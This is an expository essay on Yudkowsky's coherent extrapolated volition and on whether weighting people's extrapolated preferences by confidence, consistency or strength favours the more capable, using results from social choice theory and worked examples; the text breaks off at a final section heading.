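# Does weighting people's extrapolated preferences by confidence or coherence favour the more capable?

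## The weighting rule and what it means to favour capable people

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about the goal that designers should give to an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would first work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the person they wish to be. This is that person's extrapolated preference, or extrapolated volition. The AI would then act on the extrapolated preferences that agree across humanity.

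The second step needs a rule for combining billions of preferences that may conflict. In the 2004 version, strong preferences count for more than weak ones, and consistent preferences count for more than self-contradictory ones. The rule doesn't refer to any class of people, but strong, settled and consistent preferences may be more common among people who are articulate, well educated or reflective. If so, the rule gives those people extra influence over the AI's conduct, even though nobody decided to defer to them.

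### Extrapolating one person's preference

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, because he asked for box A only to get the diamond. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes Fred's decision (box A) from his volition (box B). Extrapolating here means imagining that Fred knows where the diamond is and asking which box he would then take.

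This case is easy because only one fact separates the real Fred from the imagined one. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. He would write different code depending on the course his education took. In another case, Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill and which he hopes to outgrow. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

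Extrapolation can change what a person knows, how well they reason and what sort of person they are. A later encyclopedia article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists much the same changes: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge and some added self-control. In the 2004 proposal, people also "grow up farther together", meaning that the AI extrapolates their interactions as well as each individual mind.

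### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how well an extrapolation goes. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. Whether a person will want a banana tomorrow has spread if there is a 30% chance they will, depending on events no one can compute in advance, but not if they will predictably want one or predictably not want one. Extrapolation can reduce spread. For example, someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. Extrapolation can also increase spread when a person is unsure what kind of person to become and hundreds of other choices depend on the answer.

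*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, a man might not want a banana if he were given one, but complain indignantly that he wanted one if he were not, so neither outcome would satisfy him.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated preference to the person as they are now, and how shaky the steps that led to it are. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in retrospect, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve. At long distance, they would find their own extrapolated preference incomprehensible.

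### What raises and lowers coherence

Yudkowsky uses these quantities to define "coherence" as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions are free of muddle and spread on the matter in question and face no strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less. It also rises when individuals support their wishes more, "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy".

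The last phrase is the closest the 2004 rule comes to naming a trait of capable people. Anyone can feel strong emotion, but a settled philosophy sounds more like the product of leisure, vocabulary and practice in arguing with oneself. On that reading, the rule favours the educated. However, Yudkowsky does not define the phrase, and it could also cover a firm religious or moral conviction that took no schooling to acquire. The rule would then favour the devout or the stubborn at least as much as the philosophically trained.

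A second feature of the rule limits the damage to people whose preferences are muddled, because they keep more of their power to object than of their power to ask for something. Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. Steering humanity into a narrow future takes more consensus than steering it away from one, and spread, muddle and distance weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". He imagines far-off future selves who have an 80% chance of placing huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That might be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but still a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

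A discount for distance could disadvantage the less informed more directly. On a technical question, the hunter-gatherer's extrapolated view is much further from his present self than a programmer's is from hers, so the discount would weaken his "yes" more than hers. Yudkowsky does not settle whether the discount applies to each person or only to the extrapolation of humanity as a whole, and the objection matters only if it applies to each person.

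### Agreement between people and consistency within one person

Readers often confuse two kinds of coherence. *Collective coherence* is agreement between different people's extrapolated preferences, and is what "coherent" means in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky compares it to a laser. He suggests that hatreds between hostile peoples cancel out, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes add up like photons in step. *Individual coherence* is consistency within one person's preferences, and muddle is the lack of it.

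Either can occur without the other. A population of perfectly consistent people who each want a different pizza topping has no collective coherence about pizza. The same people, with any amount of confusion about toppings, may agree completely that they do not want a runaway AI to turn them into paperclips. (Both examples are Arbital's.)

A wiki page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of CEV took place, preserves a later correction by Yudkowsky. He wrote that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition is bound to be coherent. But he also wrote of running the AI on "an extrapolated human", in the singular, which can understandably lead readers to look for coherence within a single person.

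Critics who infer from the word "coherent" in CEV's name that it rewards coherent thinkers have misread it, because a requirement of collective coherence is by itself only about how far people agree. Individual coherence matters separately, when a person's wishes get less weight because they are muddled, and the complaint should be directed there.

### A muddled 60% against an unmuddled 10%

Yudkowsky writes that coherence "is not a simple question of a majority vote". In his one numerical example, the 10% of humanity who oppose something strongly and without muddle might counter the 60% who want it only mildly and in a muddled way. The percentages are illustrative, and he offers no formula. The example combines two differences, since the minority both cares more and has a more consistent preference.

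To separate the two, suppose each person in the majority has a preference of strength 1 and each person in the minority has one of strength 3. Suppose also that muddle reduces the majority's preference to 0.3 of its force and the minority's to 0.9. These values are also assumptions, chosen only to show how the parts interact.

| What counts | The 60% | The 10% | Heavier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 60 | 10 | Majority |
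| Strength only | 60 × 1 = 60 | 10 × 3 = 30 | Majority |
| Muddle discount only | 60 × 0.3 = 18 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | Majority |
| Strength and muddle discount | 60 × 1 × 0.3 = 18 | 10 × 3 × 0.9 = 27 | Minority |

The majority is six times as large as the minority, so the minority prevails only if each of its members carries more than six times the weight of a majority member. Its members have threefold advantages in both strength and consistency, which multiply to nine. Someone who checked each adjustment separately would correctly find that the majority still wins, but would miss that the two together reverse the result.

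The result depends on the numbers chosen. With a strength ratio above six, the minority would win on strength alone. It also depends on multiplying the two factors, which is a guess about how they combine. If a threshold rule instead excluded preferences that were too muddled, a minority of any size would beat a majority whose preference was excluded. To "counter" a preference may also mean only to block it. Since Yudkowsky wants blocking to be easier than creating, the 10% might, on these figures, stop the majority's project but lack the consensus to carry out one of its own.

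The combined rule gives each member of the minority a weight of 2.7 and each member of the majority 0.3. The example leaves out 30% of humanity. If all of them joined the majority with the same weak and muddled preference, the sides would only tie, at 27 each. If instead the minority shrank from 10% of humanity to 8% because some members switched sides, and their new preferences were as strong and consistent as their old ones, the majority would win by 23.4 to 21.6.

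### The later standing of the rule

Yudkowsky demoted this formula in the same text, two days after he first wrote it, so it should not be treated as settled. He had come to see CEV mainly as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would want in its place. Rules that tie the AI's acts to the balance of coherence push every decision towards compromise, including decisions about how to stop compromising, so the system may never escape its programmers' first design. He therefore reclassified the rules as optional features of a later arrangement, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". They could appear in the starting procedure only if they did not obstruct its replacement. He wanted a "sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely.

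That doesn't resolve the difficulty, because a win can be strong by headcount or by weight. Other passages of the 2004 text suggest headcount. Yudkowsky mentions "a majority vote of extrapolated volitions" and a forecast that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition.

Arbital's article keeps the half of the old rule that concerns strength of preference. It says a CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote", because a few people with a strong extrapolated preference may balance many with a weak one. For example, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes such cruelty should be able to prevent it. The article also has the AI extrapolate everyone "with equal weight". It reconciles the two ideas through philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has a limited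 stock of influence and may use a large part of it on the decision it cares most about. This part is unfinished. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection that the model's original bargaining baseline, a lottery for dictator, could let a few people who sincerely wish others harm extort enormous concessions.

The later article contains no discount for muddle and is friendlier to inconsistent people. It considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. One could help such a person by letting them choose among all three at once, or by finding out which they would enjoy most. The article lists refusing to deal with them because their preferences form no consistent ranking as an unhelpful response. It does not rule out a discount, though, because one can help people with muddled preferences and still count them for less when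 they disagree with others.

For these reasons, the 2004 rule is best treated as a clear example of a family of weighting rules. Anyone who combines extrapolated preferences must decide whether strength, consistency, confidence or stability gives a preference more weight, and the question of whether this favours more capable people arises for each.

### Capability, influence and unchosen deference

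*Capability* here means knowledge, reasoning skill, articulateness and the habit of reflection. A person can have some of these without the others and may, for example, reason well but never ask what they want from life. Studies usually measure test scores or education instead, which capture some of these traits better than others.

A person's *influence* is how much the collective result would change if that person's preferences changed. (Yudkowsky uses the word differently, for the acts that the AI carries out on humanity's behalf.) Influence depends on everyone else's preferences and on the person's own weight. Someone with a weight of 2.7 has no influence over a question that the rest of humanity has already decided by a wide margin, while someone with a weight of 0.3 has a great deal when the two sides are evenly matched.

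*Unchosen deference* is extra influence that a rule gives some people without anyone having decided to grant it. By contrast, Arbital's article proposes that the people who contributed to building the AI should get a yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity, weighted by their contribution. This inequality is deliberate and written down, so an outsider can read the clause and object to it. Yudkowsky rejects openly favouring the able, and strongly dislikes the suggestion of weighting people according to their wisdom and kindness. If the muddle discount gave reflective people more say, it would do so without a clause saying so.

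The rule gives capable people extra influence only if it adds weight for some trait and capable people have more of that trait in their *extrapolated* preferences. Reading the rule can establish only the first condition, because the second is a claim about people and about extrapolation. Some argue that extrapolation would lift everyone to the same level and so remove the difference. Even if both conditions hold, the extra influence changes the outcome only on questions where capable people want something different from everyone else.

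### Why an anonymous rule can hide the effect

The usual formal check for equal treatment does not detect unchosen deference. It comes from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, a founding result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual views into a decision. May considered a choice between two options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* restates his theorem, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

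- It gives an answer for every possible combination of votes.
- It is *anonymous*: if the same votes come from different people, the result stays the same.
- It is neutral between the options, so that reversing every vote reverses the result.
- It responds positively to votes, so that a switch towards an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour.

Anonymity is the condition that concerns equality between persons. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021) note in *Equitable Voting Rules* that May said it was more usually called equality. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* treats anonymity as capturing voting equality, one of the political theorist Robert Dahl's criteria for democracy. The standard violation is to weight a vote according to who casts it. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a set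 of slides on May's paper, gives the example of majority voting in which individual 1's vote counts twice.

In May's setting, each person supplies only a direction: for the first option, for the second, or indifferent. A rule that ignores names can then use only the number of people in each camp, so anonymity guarantees that every vote counts equally. The CEV rule uses the direction of a person's preference, *v* (+1 or −1), its strength, *s*, and what remains after the muddle discount, *c*. One simple version of the rule multiplies the three for each person, adds up the products, and picks the first option if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. This rule is anonymous, because shuffling the names while keeping each person's *v*, *s* and *c* together doesn't change the total. It is also neutral and positively responsive, as long as nobody's weight is zero. It therefore meets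 May's conditions in this extended form without being majority rule, because its weights depend on features of the preference rather than on who holds it.

An anonymous rule can still give people unequal influence. Suppose Ana's preference has a weight of 2.7, and Ben's and Cleo's have 0.3 each. Ana wants a park and the other two want a car park, so the park wins by 2.7 to 0.6. Relabelling the three people doesn't change the result. The swap test instead exchanges what they want while keeping their weights fixed. Ana now wants the car park, the others want the park, and the car park wins. Ana gets her way in both cases, so on this question she is in effect a dictator, which relabelling alone would not have shown.

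Anonymity can also fail when influence is equal. Bartholdi and colleagues describe nine voters in three counties of three, where each county elects a representative by majority and the representatives then decide by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, A wins two counties and the decision. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, B wins, although the totals are still five to four. The rule is therefore not anonymous, but Bartholdi and colleagues show that every voter has the same chance of being pivotal, meaning that a change in their vote could change the result.

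Their argument assumes that all voters choose at random, independently and with the same probabilities. If the strength and consistency of everyone's preferences were likewise drawn at random from the same distribution, the CEV rule would also give each person the same expected influence, and Ana's advantage over Ben would be luck. But if people with more schooling or a greater habit of reflection regularly get higher weights, her advantage reflects a bias towards that kind of person.

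## Weighting by confidence, stability or individual coherence

A designer might give reflective people more weight on purpose. A group is more likely to answer a question correctly if it listens more to the members who are usually right, and confidence and consistency may help to identify them. A designer might reward stability for a different reason. If someone gives the same answer on different days and under different wordings, that answer is more likely to be what they really want.

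### How to measure the three qualities

Confidence is the easiest to measure, because one can ask people how likely they think they are to be right. It differs from strength of preference, since someone may be certain that they prefer tea to coffee but hardly care which they get.

An assessor has to measure a preference more than once to tell how stable it is. Suppose each reading of a preference between two options matches the person's true preference with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. Two readings then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 82% if *p* is 0.9 and 52% if *p* is 0.6, so the assessor can estimate *p* from how often the readings agree. However, a person who makes the same mistake every time would look perfectly stable.

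Researchers can measure individual coherence precisely when the judgements are probabilities. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 0.4 that Buzz Aldrin was, and 0.8 that it was one or the other. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they exceed it by 0.3. The nearest consistent set is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, and the straight-line distance between the two sets is about 0.17. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) use this distance to measure incoherence in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. One of the formulas they test gives a person at distance *d* a weight of e^(−β*d*), where β sets the severity of the penalty. If β is 10, the person above gets a weight of about 0.18, while a perfectly consistent person gets 1. If β is 0, everyone counts equally, and if β is 100, the same small inconsistency reduces the person's weight almost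 to nothing.

A similar measure for preferences might count how many choices a person would have to reverse to remove every cycle, such as the one between onions, pineapple and mushrooms in Arbital's example. The designer would again decide how harsh the penalty should be.

### The log-odds rule

The accuracy argument can be stated exactly for a group choosing between two options, one of which is better by a standard that everyone shares. Suppose each option is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, each voter picks the better option with a known probability *p*, and voters make mistakes independently. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) show that the group is then most likely to choose correctly if it gives each voter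 a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The reasoning applies Bayes' theorem. If a voter who is right 90% of the time supports option A, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If a voter who is right 60% of the time supports option B, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, the two votes together favour A by 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up the weights on each side and choose the heavier side. With natural logarithms, the weights are as follows.

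| Chance of being right | Odds | Weight | Relative to a voter at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their support counts as evidence against an option.

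Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. If one of the best members decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. Simple majority voting lowers this to 87.7%, but weighted voting raises it to 92.7%. The weights let the two best members decide when they agree and let the other three break the tie when they don't, so the weaker members still improve the result.

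In a group of three with chances of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 of being right, however, the best member outweighs the other two together and so decides everything. If the weakest member improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the best rule becomes simple majority. The best member then has only one vote in three, although their weight has not changed.

This rule is meant to favour capable voters. Anyone who adopts it knows whom it favours, by how much and why, so the extra influence isn't unchosen deference. That changes if the designer doesn't know *p* and uses confidence instead. The substitution works for well-calibrated people, who are right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. But someone who says 90% and is right only 60% of the time gets 5.4 times the weight they should.

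### Large groups and shared mistakes

The benefit of weighting shrinks as the group grows. According to the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of a simple majority approaches 100% as their number rises. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right about 98% of the time. Shapley and Grofman note that simple majority rule may be close to the best rule in large groups. A rule for combining the preferences of all humanity would have billions of voters, so weighting them would add almost nothing if they were independent and right more often than not.

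In reality they would not be independent. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, call the assumption "clearly very restrictive" and mention similar background and training among the reasons it fails. Shapley and Grofman construct an extreme case in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, although nobody knows which. A unanimous vote is then always mistaken, and the group would do best to reverse it.

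For more ordinary cases, they suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members' judgements are related, and weighting each bloc as if it were one voter. This can work against educated people. Suppose ten people each have a 0.9 chance of being right, but all learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer. Together they should get a weight of 2.20, not 22, so six independent voters with a 0.6 chance each, whose weights add up to 2.43, should outweigh them. A rule that gave each of the ten a high weight for their confidence or consistency would count one source of knowledge ten times.

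### Does consistency signal accuracy?

Collins and colleagues tested coherence weighting by reanalysing two sets of experiments. The first came from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013), in which 58 psychology undergraduates answered questions on 60 general-knowledge topics. For each topic, the students judged how likely it was that statement A was true, that A was false, that statement B was true, and that either A or B was true. Thirty students saw the linked statements separated by other topics, and 28 saw them one after another. Karvetski and colleagues reported that their method improved on a simple average by up to 30%. The method both adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment.

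Collins and colleagues first made everyone's answers consistent to isolate the effect of the weights. They drew simulated groups of up to 100 people from the participants, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared weighted with unweighted averages. In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4%.

The second set of experiments had 2,858 participants, who read about an imaginary island with two species of turtle. They learned facts such as how common each species was and how often it carried a certain gene, and had to work out other probabilities from them. The largest reduction in error here was 38.0%. Both figures come from the most favourable of many combinations of group size, formula and penalty, so they are upper limits, not typical gains.

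Collins and colleagues explain each result in a different way. On the turtle task, an answer is right because it follows from the given numbers by the rules of probability, so consistent reasoning produces accurate answers. On the moon question, consistency is only a sign of knowledge, because a student who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 1, 0 and 1, which is consistent even if the student has never heard of those rules.

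That sign is more useful for judging an answer than for judging a person. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their consistency on the *other* 59 topics, the gains were much smaller, and they almost disappeared for students who saw the linked statements together. On the turtle task, consistency on one half helped predict accuracy on the other, since both halves required the same skill. The general-knowledge results therefore give little support to a rule that gives consistent people more weight on every subject.

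The gains on general knowledge were also larger when the linked statements were far apart. Students who saw them together could notice the connection and make their numbers add up without knowing the answer. Similarly, if a rule rewards consistent preferences, people practised at avoiding contradictions could get extra weight for presenting a view skilfully, whatever its other merits.

Some people were consistent without being accurate. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which is perfectly consistent but usually wrong. When inconsistency was penalised most harshly, groups of 100 were somewhat less accurate than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because the larger groups were more likely to include one of these participants. Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon would also get the highest possible score for consistency.

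### Confidence and willingness to compromise

Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, proposes that the more confident people are in a belief, the less they should have to compromise on it. His example is a central bank committee that will raise interest rates only if doing so is likely to cause limited harm to both the labour and property markets. Laura, a labour specialist, puts the chance of limited harm at 90% for labour and 10% for property. Ray, a property specialist, puts it at 10% for labour and 90% for property. Each therefore thinks there is only a 9% chance that the harm will be limited in both markets.

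A weighted average of Laura's and Ray's views keeps the 9% whatever weights the committee chooses, even though they agree on that figure only because their opposite disagreements about the two markets happen to cancel out. Hill's method sorts each person's beliefs into layers by confidence, and the group sets aside the less confident layers until the rest are compatible. If Laura is firm only about labour and Ray only about property, the group keeps a 90% chance of limited harm in each market, so the chance of limited harm in both must be at least 80%.

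The method gives Laura more weight on labour and less on property. An ordinary weighted average can't do this, because it gives her one weight for everything. Hill cites psychological research showing that in many domains, a person's confidence in a judgement correlates with whether it is correct. He also builds a simple model in which his method gets closer to the truth, on average, than weighted averaging. As he describes it, the research compares judgements with the confidence people have in them. That supports trusting Laura more on the subjects she is sure about, but it doesn't show that someone who is confident about everything is right more often than someone who doubts everything.

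Hill also has to relate one person's level of confidence to another's. His framework allows a separate conversion for each person, which could correct for habitual boldness or modesty if somebody knew how large the correction should be. Without that correction, a bold person concedes less than a modest one with equally good evidence.

### Errors about means and differences about ends

Hill's method combines beliefs, and the log-odds rule requires a question with a right answer. Nitzan and Paroush write that their voters are "unanimously agreed upon ends" and may conflict only over means. Whether either method applies to preferences depends on whether people disagree about ends or means.

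Two people disagree about means if they want the same result but differ over how to get it. At least one of them is then mistaken, as Fred is when he asks for box A. They disagree about ends if they want different results, and in that case both may know all the facts and reason perfectly.

Many real disputes involve both questions of fact and questions about ends. Suppose a dam would supply electricity to a city and flood a valley. How much power it would produce and how many houses would be lost are factual questions, and engineers should count for more in answering them. Whether the power is worth the loss of the valley is a question about ends. An engineer who is right 90% of the time about water flow has not shown any special ability to judge how much the valley should matter. If a rule weighted only people's final votes for or against the dam, the extra weight engineers earned on the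 factual questions would also apply to the question about ends.

A designer can avoid this by first using weighted judgements to establish the facts, then asking everyone what they want given those facts and counting the answers equally. CEV already has something like the first stage, because extrapolation is supposed to correct each person's factual mistakes before the rule combines people's preferences. If extrapolation succeeds, the accuracy argument gives little reason to weight those preferences unequally. If the AI is still unsure of a fact, it can give more weight to the judgements of the people most reliable on that fact without giving them more say over ends.

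Some people believe that questions about ends have right answers too. They could reply that the log-odds rule still applies, with *p* as the chance of being right about what is good. The difficulty is finding *p*. Shapley and Grofman suggest three ways to do so for ordinary judgements, and none works well here:

- Track records need an independent way to check answers, and nobody has an agreed one for questions about ends.
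- Ratings by other voters would show whose moral judgement people respect, which may not be the same as whose judgement is good.
- One could treat the majority view of an infinitely large electorate as correct. Competence would then mean closeness to the majority, and someone who dissented most of the time would get a negative weight.

The last option would reward people for being typical, whether or not they are reflective.

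The logic of combining preferences doesn't determine the weights either. In *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) start from the natural requirement that if two separate groups each prefer one option to another, the combined group must prefer it too. They show that, under some technical conditions, the group's preferences must be a weighted average of individual preferences, with each person's weight the same whoever else is in the group. Equal weights meet this requirement, and so do weights based on confidence, schooling or height.

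### Unsteady readings of a preference

A weaker argument does apply to ends, and it is the best argument for rewarding stability. Suppose each person has their own true preference between options A and B, and an assessor's reading of it is correct with probability *p*. If the reading is A and nothing else is known, then A suits the person with probability *p* and B suits them with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected balance in favour of A is 2*p* − 1. An assessor who wants to satisfy as many people as possible should therefore weight each reading by 2*p* − 1. This is 0.8 for a steady person at 0.9 and 0.2 for an unsteady person at 0.6, so the steady person gets four times the weight even though there is no common right answer.

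The discount applies to poor evidence about what a person wants, not to the person's claim to get it. Confusing the two can produce the wrong result when unsteady people want something different from steady people. Suppose 100 steady people all want A and 120 unsteady people all want B. Each reading of a person's preference is correct with probability 0.9 for the steady group and 0.6 for the unsteady group. On average, the readings will show 90 of the steady group for A and 10 for B, and 48 of the unsteady group for A and 72 for B.

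| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 100 | 120 |
| Readings counted equally | 138 | 82 |
| Readings weighted by 2*p* − 1 | 81.6 | 22.4 |
| Readings corrected for each group's error rate | 100 | 120 |

Counting the readings equally already gives the wrong winner, and weighting by stability increases A's share from 63% to 78%. The correction in the last row uses the same information about reliability to scale the unsteady group's readings up rather than down. If those readings are right only 60% of the time, 60% support for B is what one would expect if the whole group wanted B. The 2*p* − 1 weights went wrong because they were based on treating each person as equally likely to prefer A or B, without using the evidence from the rest of the group's readings.

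The assessor can also take more readings. If the errors are independent, taking the majority of about 40 readings raises a person's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, and there is then no reason to discount that person. Collins and colleagues cite Miller and Steyvers (2017), in which repeated questions improved the accuracy of group rankings, so the extra answers can be useful even when a right answer exists.

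More readings won't help if the preference itself keeps changing. Yudkowsky calls this spread. Giving the preference little weight then doesn't neglect a settled wish, because the person has none on that question. The same person might still firmly oppose a third option, so a low weight on one choice shouldn't automatically apply to their other choices.

### Asking for a coherent result instead of coherent people

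A rule can also favour coherence without weighting people by it. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes such a rule as a simpler alternative to CEV. He objects to extrapolation and rewrites the story of Fred to explain why. In his version, Fred wants to marry Susie, and the AI concludes that a more mature Fred would be disgusted by the idea. Goertzel would be very wary of an AI that told him what he "really" wanted in this way, so his method starts from what people want and believe now.

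He treats each person's goals and beliefs as one set, because the meaning of a goal often depends on beliefs. The AI then searches for a single set that does well on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that a short description is enough to state it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
- Evidence supports its beliefs.

All four criteria apply to the result, so an individual's set of goals and beliefs need not be consistent, and no term in the formula lowers a person's weight for being muddled. The evidence criterion applies only to beliefs, so it addresses mistakes about how to achieve goals without changing the goals themselves. Even for beliefs, Goertzel wants to favour factual correctness without always overriding people's attitudes, because it is hard to know how someone who has built their goals around a false belief would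 react to losing it.

He also considers comparing the result with the goals and beliefs people show in a reflective frame of mind, to exclude those they hold in a rage or a manic state. This favours each person's calmer moments over their angrier ones but, unlike the muddle discount, gives no extra weight to people who reflect more than others.

Goertzel's experience with a probabilistic reasoning program suggests a further risk in making each person's views consistent before combining them with other people's. He found that repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time sometimes led to a set very different from the original, even when a consistent set existed close by. A person with many contradictions needs many such repairs, so there are more chances for them to end up with views they would not recognise.

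The method leaves several choices open, including how to balance the four criteria and which kind of average to use for similarity. Suppose one possible result has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to three people's views, and another has 0.6 to each. The first scores higher on the ordinary average, by 0.63 to 0.60. The second scores higher on the harmonic average, which penalises low values more heavily, by 0.60 to 0.25. Goertzel considers this freedom a feature and expects people to argue about the settings. In this example, the argument would be about whether the result may disregard the person who differs most from the other two.

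## Weighting by strength of preference

If a rule weights preferences by strength, whether it may disregard a dissenter depends on how much the dissenter cares.

Counting how many people prefer each option leaves out how much each person has at stake. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell a case that shows this. Someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under option X, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option Y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five children prefer X, yet almost nobody would choose it for them.

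Arbital's example of the small group that prevents cruelty to animals relies on the same reasoning. According to the article, if strength of preference counts, animal-rights activists do not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals.

Minorities may need this protection more with a powerful AI than in ordinary politics. Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), imagines a 51% majority that agrees about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that always picks the option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote would choose to hurt them. A real majority that barely cared would hold back for fear of a civil war, but a powerful AI could carry out the persecution without the majority sacrificing or risking anything. If the rule counted strength of preference, the 49% could expect to win,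 because they would care far more about avoiding the harm than the majority would about inflicting it.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing unit

A rule needs numbers to compare one person's stake with another's. Economists usually get them from choices between gambles. They assign a utility of 0 to a person's worst outcome and 1 to the best. If the person finds a third outcome exactly as good as a gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst, its utility is 0.5. This works for anyone whose choices meet the consistency conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it shows how large the gap between two outcomes is *for that person*, compared with the gap between two others.

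However, the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, since all the numbers could be multiplied by a thousand and still describe the same preferences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

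The best-known result on combining such utilities is by Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies a version of it to an AI, with three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences, and the AI's, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the AI.
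- There is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way.

The AI must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ, with a fixed weight for each person.

A comment on the post shows that the AI can pick an option nobody prefers if a person's weight varies by subject. A woman values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and a man values them at 100 and 150, so both prefer the breast cancer cure. Suppose the AI doubles the woman's score for the breast cancer cure and the man's for the prostate cancer cure, because each disease mostly affects that person's sex. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI picks the prostate cancer cure. A discount for muddle could have the same effect if it were heavier on some subjects than on others.

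The theorem does not fix the size of the weights. Halving someone's weight while doubling their utility numbers leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until people's utilities share a unit. Jacob Nebel argues in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* that the weighted sum makes sense even if well-being is not comparable between people, because the weights can be constants with their own units. Even if he is right, a designer still has to choose the weights.

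One can also measure strength without gambles, by asking whether a move from A to B matters more to someone than a move from C to D. According to *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference* (1979), the resulting numbers need not be related in any particular way to those from gambles. Choices between gambles also reflect attitudes to risk, so two people who care equally about an outcome may get different numbers if one is more cautious.

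Some decisions don't need a precise unit. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) gives the example of Zara, whose family is healthy and safe, and Juan, whose family is dying of haemorrhagic fever. Hardly anyone would dispute that Zara is better off. Pivato argues that such rough comparisons can settle many public questions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions. They can also settle the kindergarten case. Closer disputes need a finer scale, and the choice of scale affects who wins.

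### Ten issues and one issue

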